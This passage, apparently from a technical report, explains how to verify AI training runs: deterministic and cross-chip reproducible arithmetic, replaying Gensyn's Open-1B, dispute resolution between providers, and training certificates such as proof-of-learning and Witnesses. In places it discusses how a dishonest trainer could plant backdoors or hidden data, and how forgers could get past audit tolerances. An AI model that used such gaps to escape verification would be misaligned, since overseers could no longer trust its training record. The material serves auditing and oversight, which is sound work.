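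They found that most of the waiting came from a poor schedule. Suppose four processors must each contribute to four blocks of results, A to D. If all four start on A, they finish together and three have to wait to add their contributions. In the "shift" schedule of DASH, processor 1 takes the blocks in the order A, B, C, D, processor 2 takes B, C, D, A, processor 3 takes C, D, A, B and processor 4 takes D, A, B, C. No two processors work on the same block at once, and block A always receives its contributions in the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

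Language models need a variant of the schedule because each token attends only to earlier ones, which would give some processors far more work than others. DASH either pairs long tasks with short ones or processes the blocks in reverse order. Pairing is optimal in theory, but for some model shapes it uses up the GPU's fastest memory, and reversing the order is quicker.

On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, DASH ran the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times faster than FlashAttention-3. If that best gain applied to the case with the 37.9% loss, about a fifth of the speed would still be lost. Attention is only part of the work, so over a whole layer DASH saved about 5% on average compared with the earlier deterministic version. Qiang and colleagues say this matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

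Adding numbers in a fixed order does not have to be slow. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven successive steps, but a balanced tree, which adds them in pairs and then adds the resulting sums in pairs, takes three. Yang and colleagues built such trees into Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Of 27 kernels, 19 ran within 10% of their speed with a free order, and five of those tested on NVIDIA's H100 were faster. For whole training runs, Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of NVIDIA's Megatron Core.

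At least one leading developer has gone through its whole training system in this way. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes deterministic kernels for both training and inference (running a finished model). It had to repair several operations separately:

- For the backward pass of attention, it replaced atomic additions with a separate buffer for each processor, and then added up the buffers in a fixed order.
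- Its models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. GPUs that returned results from the experts used to compete for places in the receiving chip's memory. DeepSeek now settles the order of the tokens beforehand and keeps the senders' results apart.
- One small matrix multiplication runs too slowly unless the GPU splits its sums. DeepSeek stores each part separately and adds the parts in a later kernel.

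DeepSeek says these kernels add minimal overhead but gives no overall figure. It wanted them for debugging, analysing instability, and keeping behaviour consistent when the training and inference software work together. It does not mention outside audits, and an auditor would have further questions. For example, to halve the traffic between GPUs, DeepSeek randomly rounds some gradients (the numbers the optimiser uses to calculate each weight's change) up or down, and a replay would have to make the same random choices.

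### The same result when the work is split differently

DeepSeek's kernels are also batch-invariant, so a token gives the same bits wherever it sits in a batch. cuBLAS cannot guarantee this, so DeepSeek replaced it with its own library. DeepSeek also gave up a common technique that spreads the attention calculation for one text over several processors. That left processors idle whenever the texts did not fill the GPU, so DeepSeek wrote a second kernel that spreads each leftover text over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel.

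Batch invariance does not cover a change in the number of GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues list EasyScale, a 2023 system that kept training identical when a different number of GPUs shared the batch. It took less than 1% extra time, but did not address the other ways of splitting a model.

CertiSum makes the result independent of the order of addition. The three-digit computer never has to round when it adds whole numbers whose sizes total less than 1,000, such as 200, 30 and 4, so every order gives the same answer. CertiSum checks for the same situation in real training.

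It works with MXFP4, a format that stores numbers in blocks of 32. Each block has one shared scale, a power of two, and each number is stored as one of a few values between −6 and 6. Every product in a sum is then a whole multiple of a small unit. A 32-bit floating-point running total can hold any whole number of units up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than that, no partial sum is rounded, whatever order the products are added in.

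Adding up those sizes for every sum would take as much computation as the multiplication. Instead, CertiSum records three figures for each row of a matrix when it converts the row to 4 bits: the total size of the entries, the largest size, and the sum of the squares. For the rows (3, −1, 2) and (4, 5, −2), the products have sizes 12, 5 and 4, which total 21. The recorded figures give three upper limits on that total. The total size of the first row times the largest size in the second is 6 × 5 = 30. The largest size in the first row times the total size of the second is 3 × 11 = 33. The square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, √(14 × 45), is about 25.1. CertiSum uses the smallest limit, 25.1. It reuses each row's figures for every sum that involves the row.

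When the limit is below 2^24, CertiSum keeps the fast result. Otherwise it runs two tighter but slower checks, and if those also fail, it recalculates the sum exactly. In the tests on web text, 99.2% of the matrix results needed no more than 24 bits. But attention and most gradient calculations rarely pass the checks, so CertiSum sends them straight to the exact kernels. These calculations make up 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

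CertiSum assigns every number to a block of 32 by its position in the whole matrix, so splitting the work differently across GPUs doesn't change the blocks or their scales. The GPUs also keep their partial sums exact and round only after combining them.

Rhyner and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD GPUs and changing the set-up every 40 steps. The run started on one GPU, then moved to four that split the batch, two that split the text, four that split the matrices, and finally two that split the batch. The loss (the measure of the model's error) matched that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU bit for bit at every step, and the saved weights and optimiser states matched too. Without exact sums, the same training diverged at step 41, right after the first change, and its loss was later off by up to 4.2%.

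CertiSum made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% slower than the same 4-bit training without exact sums, and up to 77.3% slower on small inputs. Because 4-bit arithmetic is fast, it was still as fast as or faster than ordinary 16-bit training on the larger inputs. CertiSum's steps took 16% to 22% longer when the model trained on source code instead of web text, mostly because of extra checking and exact recalculation.

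### The same result on different makers' chips

Two different chips can add numbers in the same order and still get different results because, as Rhyner and colleagues note, chipmakers round differently inside their low-precision matrix instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using each maker's own matrix library and the same starting weights and batches. The losses on the two chips differed from the first step onward. The median gap was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on source code, and the largest was 20%.

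Srivastava and colleagues made an early attempt to get around such differences, for NVIDIA chips only. The trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Most differences between GPUs affect only the last digits of the 64-bit result, and the rounding removes them. The method fails when two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

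The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies its choices. The log must leave out results that are nowhere near a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer rounds 2.9999 up to 3 and the auditor's chip produces 3.0001, an auditor who copied the trainer and rounded up would get 4.

Srivastava and colleagues tried every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly each time. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step on average, but nobody could predict which, so the log for one step of GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes. At that rate, 10,000 steps of training this very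 small model would produce about 200 gigabytes of logs.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knew which GPU the auditor would use could try different rounding choices at the few disputed values and keep the model they liked best. Every candidate would still come from the agreed data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues think a trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of their choice this way. The researchers left training across several GPUs to future work.

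RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, does not need a log. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which fixes the order of operations on every chip. In a matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU calculate the output numbers in any order, or all at once, but makes it add the products within each one in a fixed order.

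Arun and colleagues criticise the rounding log because it is large and relies on differences between chips always staying in the extra digits. Their own method slowed training more. A Llama model with about one billion weights took 67% longer than usual to train on a large NVIDIA A100 and 374% longer on a smaller T4. The slowdown was greatest for small matrices, which leave less work for the GPU to do in parallel. This version needed chips that follow the same arithmetic standard, and it ran on one GPU at a time.

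By 2026, RepOps covered ordinary processors as well as NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues describe three differences between these chips that have nothing to do with order:

- Multiply-and-add. Many chips can calculate a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On the three-digit computer, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. With a single rounding at the end, the answer is 0.0001. RepOps always rounds twice.
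- Numbers very close to zero. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep these "subnormal" numbers by default, but Apple GPUs replace them with zero. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere, since it cannot make Apple's chips keep them.
- Random numbers. Each platform has its own generator, so the same seed gives different numbers. RepOps calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, which makes the result independent of the chip and of how the GPU divides the work.

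A replay also needs the same batches. Gensyn's data loader derives their order from the seed and the list of data files, so the order does not depend on the number of GPUs. These measures made Gensyn's Open-1B run about five times slower than it would have been with optimised standard software. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, and an auditor who used it would be relying on Gensyn's code to check Gensyn's model.

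CertiSum's exact sums also match across chip makers, because an exact sum, rounded once at the end by the same rule, has only one possible value. Rhyner and colleagues repeated their 200 steps of Qwen3-8B on the AMD and NVIDIA chips, with one and four GPUs, on both datasets. The losses and fingerprints matched at every step, and the hashes of the final weights and optimiser states matched too. The four-GPU test did not split any sum between chips, so the harder case, where sums are split, has been compared only on AMD hardware.

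The reported costs below have different baselines, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | Repeated runs | Work split differently | Different chips | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, deterministic mode | yes | no | no | 2% slower |
| DeepSeek-V4 kernels | yes | position in the batch | not reported | "minimal" |
| Rounding logs | yes | not tested | three NVIDIA models | 20–40% slower for the trainer |
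| RepOps (2026) | yes | GPUs that share a batch | ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | about five times slower |
| CertiSum | yes | yes | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 11.8–60.5% slower |

### Closed libraries, updates and the frozen stack

Critics of replay doubt that these results can carry over to every run in a large company. A run repeats bit for bit only if the framework, mathematical libraries, communication software, compiler, custom kernels and data pipeline are all deterministic. Vendors keep some of this code closed. Any update can change the bits a run produces without warning, so developers must either freeze all of the software or test it again after every change. If auditors demanded that of everyone, the critics add, developers would move their serious work to machines that nobody monitors.

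They are right that one component is enough to stop a run from repeating bit for bit. DeepSeek had to find and repair each faulty operation, and Rhyner and colleagues' guarantee for CertiSum holds only if every other operation also returns identical results on both makers' chips.

But developers already do much of this work for their own benefit. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bitwise comparison to find bugs in production training runs, on software they describe as rapidly evolving. If two runs should match bit for bit, the first operation where they differ shows an engineer where to look. Reproducibility is further along for finished models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found inference on NVIDIA GPUs deterministic except where the software used atomic operations.

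Closed code is less of an obstacle than it was. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues used experiments to work out the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers, then wrote kernels that matched it on every test on three recent NVIDIA GPUs, except where a bug they found in cuBLAS affected the results.

Updates are a more lasting problem, but a trainer does not have to freeze its software for good, because the auditor needs only the versions that produced the run being audited. A training record like Marlow's already identifies most of them through the hash of the container image and a commitment to the driver version. Marlow can update everything for its next model, but if it updates something during a run, the record has to give the step at which the change took effect.

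The container does not include the driver, which connects the software to the GPU. Yang and colleagues warn that when a program arrives without finished machine code, the driver finishes compiling it at load time, so a new driver can change the results. A trainer could avoid this by keeping the finished machine code, but that code runs only on the chips it was compiled for, and an auditor might not be able to find those chips ten years later. A method that defines the answer mathematically, as CertiSum does, should outlast the chips, because any correct implementation must return the same bits.

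Yang and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the testing. Their checker compares two compiled kernels, for NVIDIA or AMD, and determines without running them whether they will always give the same bits. It is conservative, so it sometimes reports a difference between kernels that always give the same bits. It also checks the code before the vendor's last translation step, so it cannot detect changes made in that step.

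How much the slowdown matters depends on the auditor's equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a trusted second data centre, which could use the same chips as the first. Ordinary determinism, which slows a run by a few per cent, might then be enough. Volunteers who want to check a run on their own computers need identical results across different hardware, and achieving this with RepOps makes the training run take about five times as long.

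The cross-maker tests of CertiSum used at most four GPUs and 200 steps, while Zhou and colleagues describe production runs that use many GPUs for weeks. Hardware faults occur over that time, and they note that a fault can silently corrupt the calculation and be noticed only much later. A replay on healthy machines would then produce different weights from an honest trainer's, so the trainer and auditor need to agree beforehand on how to tell a faulty chip from a false record.

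## Auditing an open training run by replaying its steps

To replay a run, an auditor needs its data, code, settings and saved states. Most developers keep at least some of these to themselves.

### Degrees of openness

Donaghy and colleagues sort models by how much their developers publish, and they add a new category for models whose training anyone can replay.

| Degree | What the developer publishes | Examples | What an outsider can check |
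|---|---|---|---|
| API only | answers to queries | GPT, Claude, Gemini | how the model behaves |
| Open weights | the final weights | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek | behaviour and internal workings |
| Open data and recipe | weights, data, code and settings | Olmo, Marin, Apertus | whether the recipe gives a similar model |
| Fully auditable | all of these, plus hashed states that others can reproduce exactly | Open-1B | whether these inputs gave these weights |

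An "open" model usually means one with open weights. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a stricter standard for AI. It requires the source code, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (Hatta, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, 2026). According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases includes the required data recipe.

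Some public and non-profit projects release much more. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that everything needed to reproduce Marin's Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens, is public on GitHub and Discord. Feuer places it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B in December 2026 with its earlier checkpoints, code, logs and the data for the main training phase. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) notes that the consortium was still preparing the data for the final phase, so outsiders could not yet repeat that phase.

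### Why an open recipe does not identify the weights

Suppose Marlow publishes what it says is Heron's full training recipe, and a university retrains the model and gets slightly different weights. The university cannot tell whether the difference came from rounding or from a few poisoned documents that Marlow left out of the recipe, and ordinary tests would probably not reveal which. It learns that the recipe produces a model of similar quality, but not whether Heron was trained with that recipe.

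The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework ranks releases in three classes, and the highest requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Hatta points out that even releasing all 17 of the framework's components does not guarantee that someone who rebuilds the model will get the same bits.

### How Gensyn built Open-1B for replay

Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026 to close this gap. It is a language model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines of eight. The release includes the whole pretraining dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program for replaying steps. Gensyn's library, RepOps, makes each operation return the same bits on different chips. Replaying a cluster's work on one device also requires using the same data in the same order and adding the GPUs' results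 in the same order.

Gensyn's data loader works from one sequence of training examples to keep the batches the same on any number of GPUs. A random-number generator, started from the run's seed, picks which of four sources (general web pages, educational web pages, code, or science and mathematics) supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds include a SHA-256 hash of the source's name, because Python's built-in hash can give a different value each time the program starts.

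The loader joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens before assigning them to GPUs. GPU r receives every window whose number leaves remainder r when divided by the number of GPUs. Window 60 therefore goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of eight, but its contents are the same in both cases. A small record of how far the loader has read in each source lets an auditor start in the middle of the run without reading all the earlier data.

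The GPUs must also add up their gradients in a fixed order. Each of the eight GPUs in a machine handles one part of the weights. Each GPU sends the others their parts of its gradient without adding anything on the way, and each GPU then adds the eight contributions to its own part in order of GPU number. Between machines, the order follows a tree. Machines 1 and 2 combine their results, as do machines 3 and 4, and those two sums are added together. The sum from machines 5 and 6 is added last.

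Even an average can differ between processors, because ordinary processors divide directly while NVIDIA GPUs multiply by a rounded reciprocal. On the three-digit computer, 2 ÷ 3 gives 0.667, but 2 × 0.333 gives 0.666. Open-1B's code avoids this difference by always multiplying by the reciprocal.

At every step, each GPU hashes its batches, weights, optimiser state and gradients. An auditor needs these hashes to check a replay between checkpoints, though they do not help to make the run reproducible.

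### Replaying one step on one device

In the main phase of training, each step used 1,152 sequences of text, and each GPU processed its 24 sequences in six small batches of four. The replay program imitates the 48 GPUs one at a time:

1. It loads a checkpoint with the weights, the optimiser state and the position in the data.
2. Acting as GPU 0, it calculates the gradients for that GPU's six small batches one after another, scales each by a sixth, and adds them up.
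3. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total in that order, and multiplies the total by one eighth. This reproduces the first machine's average.
4. It repeats this for the other five machines, combining their averages in the same tree order as the cluster, and multiplies the result by one sixth.
5. It applies the optimiser, hashes the new state, and compares the hash with the published one.

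The program combines two machines' averages as soon as both are ready, so it never has to keep all the averages at once. It stores waiting sums on disk, so a single device has enough memory to run it.

Gensyn's published checkpoints are 100 steps apart. An auditor who wants to check step 40,050 would therefore start from the checkpoint at step 40,000 and replay 49 steps before reaching it, unless somebody supplies a later state.

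### What the run cost

The run took 29.5 days, 27.8 of them spent training. On one machine, ordinary PyTorch was 6.8 times faster than Gensyn's code. On six machines it was only 5.2 times faster, because the slow network between them slowed PyTorch more. Neither figure includes the hashing, which added about six seconds to every step and widened the six-machine gap to about 6.7 times. PyTorch could have processed the same 400 billion tokens on the same machines in about four days.

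Gensyn kept the gap smaller by training most of the model in 8-bit arithmetic. Its reproducible 16-bit kernels were 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. But the 8-bit format had drawbacks. When Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design with the same recipe in ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, the final loss was about 0.2 lower than Open-1B's. They also had to repair two instabilities during Open-1B's training using only reproducible arithmetic. The usual remedy, rounding numbers up or down at random, would have required a reproducible source of random numbers inside the optimiser.

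Because of the slowdown and a limited budget, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of comparable size from the Olmo project that was trained on four trillion tokens. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a standard set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B before fine-tuning. Open-1B scored higher on a set of school science questions (36.2 against 26.1) but much lower on a test of choosing the most likely ending to a short passage (48.6 against 67.5). These results do not separate the effect of the smaller dataset from that of 8-bit training.

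### How much work an audit of the whole run would take

As a rough estimate from the published speeds, an auditor with one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step in the main phase. Such a step contains 4,718,592 tokens, and one eight-GPU machine processed 42,100 tokens a second without hashing, or about 5,260 per GPU. The smaller steps at the start would take about 10 minutes and the larger ones at the end about 30.

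Replaying all 80,957 steps would take one H100 about 880 days, roughly two thirds of the 1,330 GPU-days that Gensyn used for the run itself. Replay takes less time because a single device does no hashing between machines and doesn't wait for a network. The H100 is a data-centre chip, and Gensyn has published no replay times for the smaller machines that most volunteers would use.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps. Since the starting weights follow from the seed, the replays would form a chain from the first step to the final model. A single missing step would break the chain, because a dishonest trainer could have used hidden data there. If 810 volunteers each picked one of the 810 stretches between checkpoints at random, about 300 stretches would have no auditor. Somebody would therefore have to assign the work, and give each stretch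 to more than one person in case a volunteer lied. Gensyn's paper does not describe how to do this. The next section covers what an auditor can conclude from a random sample of steps.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the steps that outsiders have replayed. Gensyn itself ran the repeated steps on record. It trained the model in seven segments, restarting each from an earlier checkpoint, and used the hashes of the steps that it ran twice as a test. This is useful evidence that the run repeats on the same cluster, but it is not an outside audit. A poster on the underlying method, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), won the Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

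### Settling a dispute

If an auditor replays a step and gets a different hash, the published record may be false, or the auditor may have made a mistake or be lying. With a model as small as Open-1B, a third person could replay the step to check. For a large model, that person would have to download many gigabytes and have a machine with enough memory for training, so auditors need a method that takes less data and memory.

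Arun and colleagues designed Verde for a customer who hires two computing providers to run the same training job and gets back different weights. A referee, who may be the customer, knows the model's code, starting weights and data but lacks the resources to train it. The two providers must have started from the same weights, so their results must first differ at some step. If the referee finds that step, it is the only one in dispute.

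Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each provider sends the referee 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. The hashes agree up to step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800. Both providers repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th one, which narrows the dispute to steps 2,541 to 2,560. They then repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each, and the referee sees that the results first differ at step 2,547. In total, each provider repeats 420 steps, about 5% of the run. With 100 hashes in each round, the extra work falls to about 1%, but the providers have to store more checkpoints.

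In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a method for ordinary programs that finds the point of disagreement by binary search. It would take 13 rounds here instead of three. Sending a whole list of hashes at once is more efficient because hashes are so small. For Open-1B, the search over steps is already done, because Gensyn published a hash for each one.

Next, Verde splits the disputed step into its single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or an update to some of the weights. For each operation, both providers list the hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. These lists have to match the hashes that the providers gave earlier, which are Merkle roots over the operations, so neither can change its story at this point. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ and looks at how they differ:

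- If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's code.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. It came either from the starting checkpoint, where a Merkle proof settles the matter, or from an earlier operation whose output both providers had accepted.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee carries out that one operation.

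This takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The referee can also break a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces and continue the search inside it.

The method guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong answer. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude, or might share a fault because they rent machines in the same data centre. They also note that somebody has to pay the providers for duplicating the work and taking part in disputes. In an open run, anyone can be the honest party, so this condition is easier to satisfy. But that person must have replayed the step in question, because a dispute requires a second result.

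Arun and colleagues did not report a dispute over a long training run on a cluster. Resolving one would require reproducible sums across machines. Gensyn's later work on Open-1B provides these but does not connect them to disputes.

### What a replay leaves open

RepOps is proprietary. If one of its kernels contained an error or a hidden change, the cluster and every auditor would compute the same wrong numbers, and all the hashes would match. A separate team could guard against this by writing its own library to the same rules. Gensyn also has money at stake. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the company develops a blockchain network, with its own token, where AI models settle bets about real events. The network depends on anyone being able to rerun a model's decision and get identical bits.

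The audit of Open-1B covers only pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model and often use reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. A trainer could insert unwanted behaviour during this later training, but auditors have less to replay from it. Feuer describes open-source software for reinforcement learning as immature and says very little high-quality data for it is public.

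Whoever performs a replay must also be given everything it uses. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests the method on fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced to a service. The auditor replays selected intervals and sees their checkpoints, optimiser states and batches. The paper leaves hiding private weights and client data to later work. Its published evidence package omits 172 large files of checkpoints and states, giving only their locations and hashes, so readers can inspect the recorded verdicts but cannot rerun every audit from the package alone.

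### Should "open" mean replayable?

Hatta argues that bit-for-bit reproducibility should do for AI what copyleft did for software. Copyleft is a type of licence, such as the GNU General Public License of 1989, that lets anyone copy and change a program as long as they pass on the source code and the same rights. This works because source code determines the program that runs, so a user who has it can in principle rebuild the program and see what it does. But with a trained model, nobody can confirm that the weights came from the published files, or audit a trillion weights by reading them.

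Software developers faced a milder version of the problem, because someone might tamper with the machine that turns source code into the finished program. Projects such as Debian responded with reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical file. Hatta wants the same for training. The trainer would list every input, including the exact data, specify the exact software and hardware, and make the run deterministic. Independent bodies would rebuild models and publish the hashes. For a system that modifies itself, Hatta would add a signed log of every change so that each new version remained reproducible, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

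Part of Hatta's case is that copyleft is weakening anyway, because AI can rewrite a program easily enough to escape its licence. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the result under a more permissive licence, to which the original author objected. The episode suggests that source code licences are getting easier to evade, but it gives little support to replayable training, because a trainer who had used rewritten code could still publish a perfectly reproducible run. The argument about hidden data is stronger, because no amount of ordinary disclosure would solve that problem.

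The main objection to making replay a condition of openness is that many trainers cannot republish their data, because it contains personal information or copyrighted work, or because the law allowed them to copy it for analysis but not to pass it on. Their models could not count as open however much else they released. For this reason, the Open Source Initiative's definition requires a description of the data rather than the data itself. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, reply that a similar dataset is not the original, so the definition fails to require reproducibility.

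The other difficulty is overhead. Snowball was trained on 25 times as many tokens as Open-1B, and its non-profit developers are already many months behind the best open-weight models. A fivefold slowdown would put them further behind, although methods with less overhead, such as CertiSum, may reduce it. Hatta concedes that it is unrealistic to demand full reproducibility for a model with a trillion weights, and that strict rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply.

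Whether outsiders need a bit-identical replay depends on what they want to check. Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, credits much of the progress in machine learning to researchers who shared their code, datasets and benchmarks, and says this openness allowed "reasonable auditing of the technology". A scientist who wants to know whether a training method works learns more by repeating it with a different seed than by getting the same weights again. But someone who suspects the trainer of planting a backdoor needs the exact replay, since training a similar model would not reveal documents hidden in the original run. It therefore makes more sense to treat replayability as a further degree of openness, as Gensyn does, than to say that Olmo and Marin are not open.

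Hatta would phase in the requirements, starting with small, specialised models that a research group can afford to retrain. Auditors would not have to rebuild all of a larger run. Systems for government, defence and safety-critical medicine would have to meet the core requirements, but trainers in these areas are likely to hold data that they cannot publish, and a replay needs that data.

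## Certifying a run with fingerprints and random checks

To replay the whole Open-1B training run, an auditor needs the complete dataset and about two thirds of the compute that Gensyn used. The trainer can take over most of this work by collecting evidence during training and putting it in a certificate that an auditor can check with little compute. Liu and Sharma published one such system, Witnesses, in September 2026. Two earlier kinds of certificate show which problems it had to solve.

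### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but not the training history that produced them, so the trainer records that history. The record contains the weights at regular intervals, the numbers of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The trainer encrypts the record for the verifier, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

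The verifier first checks the run's starting weights. If the trainer started from random weights, a statistical test shows whether they fit the declared distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialisation.

The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between saved states and repeats the steps behind the largest moves, because a forger who jumps towards the stolen weights has to make a large move somewhere. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier accepts any weights within a set distance of the saved ones. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computing as training, but later researchers showed that a forger could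 exploit the tolerance to produce records that passed.

Even a sound proof-of-learning only makes forgery take as much computation as training. That may stop a thief, but a company that has trained on forbidden data might be willing to use even more computation to hide that. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore proposes proof-of-training-data, a certificate meant to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

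The trainer must derive its random seed from the training data. It hashes every example, combines the hashes with a short number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order. The trainer must also fix the data before it knows what the weights will be, so it cannot design examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

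The verifier then looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints. A model briefly predicts text it has just seen better than other text. Choi and colleagues measured this by subtracting the model's loss on a training example from its average loss on held-out text. In an honest run, this difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the example appeared and then fades. Checkpoints that a forger makes by blending two models do not show this pattern. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect the pattern in GPT-2, and the new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training.

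Extra data is harder to find, because the verifier does not know which text to test for. When Choi and colleagues secretly added text to one segment of a GPT-2 run, the memorisation test did not detect it. The weights had moved unusually far in that segment, though, and repeating the segment exposed the difference. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the method cannot find planted backdoors or copyright violations. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, where the trainer does not know the data in advance.

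### How Witnesses records each step

Witnesses adds a recording program to the trainer's own machines. The trainer marks the function that carries out a training step, and standard tools in JAX or PyTorch turn it into a self-contained program. The recorder hashes this program so that an auditor can confirm, without learning what it does, that every checked step used the same program. It also measures the program's size, because a very large program could contain hidden training data.

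At each training step:

1. The recorder takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state, and hashes the batch.
2. The trainer's code carries out the step, and the recorder takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The recorder derives a random number from a hash of the record so far. In the published tests this selected 1% of the steps for checking. By then the step's result is already on record.
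4. If the number selects the step, the recorder restores the old state, runs the hashed program on the same batch and compares the results. It compares the optimiser state in full, but the weights only by their fingerprint and one weight picked at random.
5. The recorder signs the record together with the hash of the previous one, and then replaces its signing key.

Since each key signs only one record, a trainer who gets hold of today's key cannot use it to rewrite yesterday's steps.

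Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the recorder first shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a much narrower matrix. Suppose a row has three weights, 3, 6 and 0. The recorder multiplies them by 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3 and adds the products to get 4. Changing any one weight changes this number. To keep it at 4, a trainer has to change at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for example by raising the first to 4 and lowering the second to 4. Keeping more numbers per row makes this harder. With 99, a hidden change has to involve at least 100 weights in that row. The multipliers stay the same throughout the run, so an auditor can later apply them to a released model and look for its fingerprint in the certificate.

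The optimiser state never leaves the machine, so no outsider has to recompute its hash. To compute the hash, the recorder multiplies the state's numbers by fresh, secret random factors. It uses the hash only to show that each step began with the state left by the previous step.

The certificate also contains a hash for every passage of a fixed length in every batch. To check whether the trainer used a particular text, someone can hash its passages and search the certificate for them. A match means the text was in the recorded data. If there is no match, and the random checks found no undeclared data, the text was probably not used. For fully open runs, Liu and Sharma offer a way to check both that a text was used and that it was not. For models with only open weights, their method protects against undeclared data, such as test questions, but not against a trainer who skipped data it claims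 to have used.

### Tests on models with up to two billion weights

Liu and Sharma trained language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights on one or two GPUs, checking 1% of the steps. With the largest model split across two NVIDIA H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead was lowest when the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, because the recorder could copy the model's state while they waited. On a small run, the training loss was identical to the last bit with and without the recorder.

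Witnesses has far less overhead than Open-1B's reproducible arithmetic because it repeats a step on the same machines with the same compiled program, so different kinds of chip don't have to produce identical results. The auditor needs only an ordinary processor. The certificate grows with the length of the run, but the auditor can stream it without storing it.

To test detection, Liu and Sharma added, removed or replaced training sequences. Witnesses caught nearly every run in which the researchers had tampered with enough text, judging by published research, to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' method often missed the added text.

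Liu and Sharma also opened a public leaderboard. A trainer streams its records to the site during the run, and the site verifies them as they arrive. It compares the data hashes with a collection of known corpora, then displays how much of the text it recognised and where that text came from. A trainer can also record a model's test questions and answers, but the site does not check how the trainer marked the answers, so a run with a valid certificate could have a wrong score.

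### What checking 1% of the steps can promise

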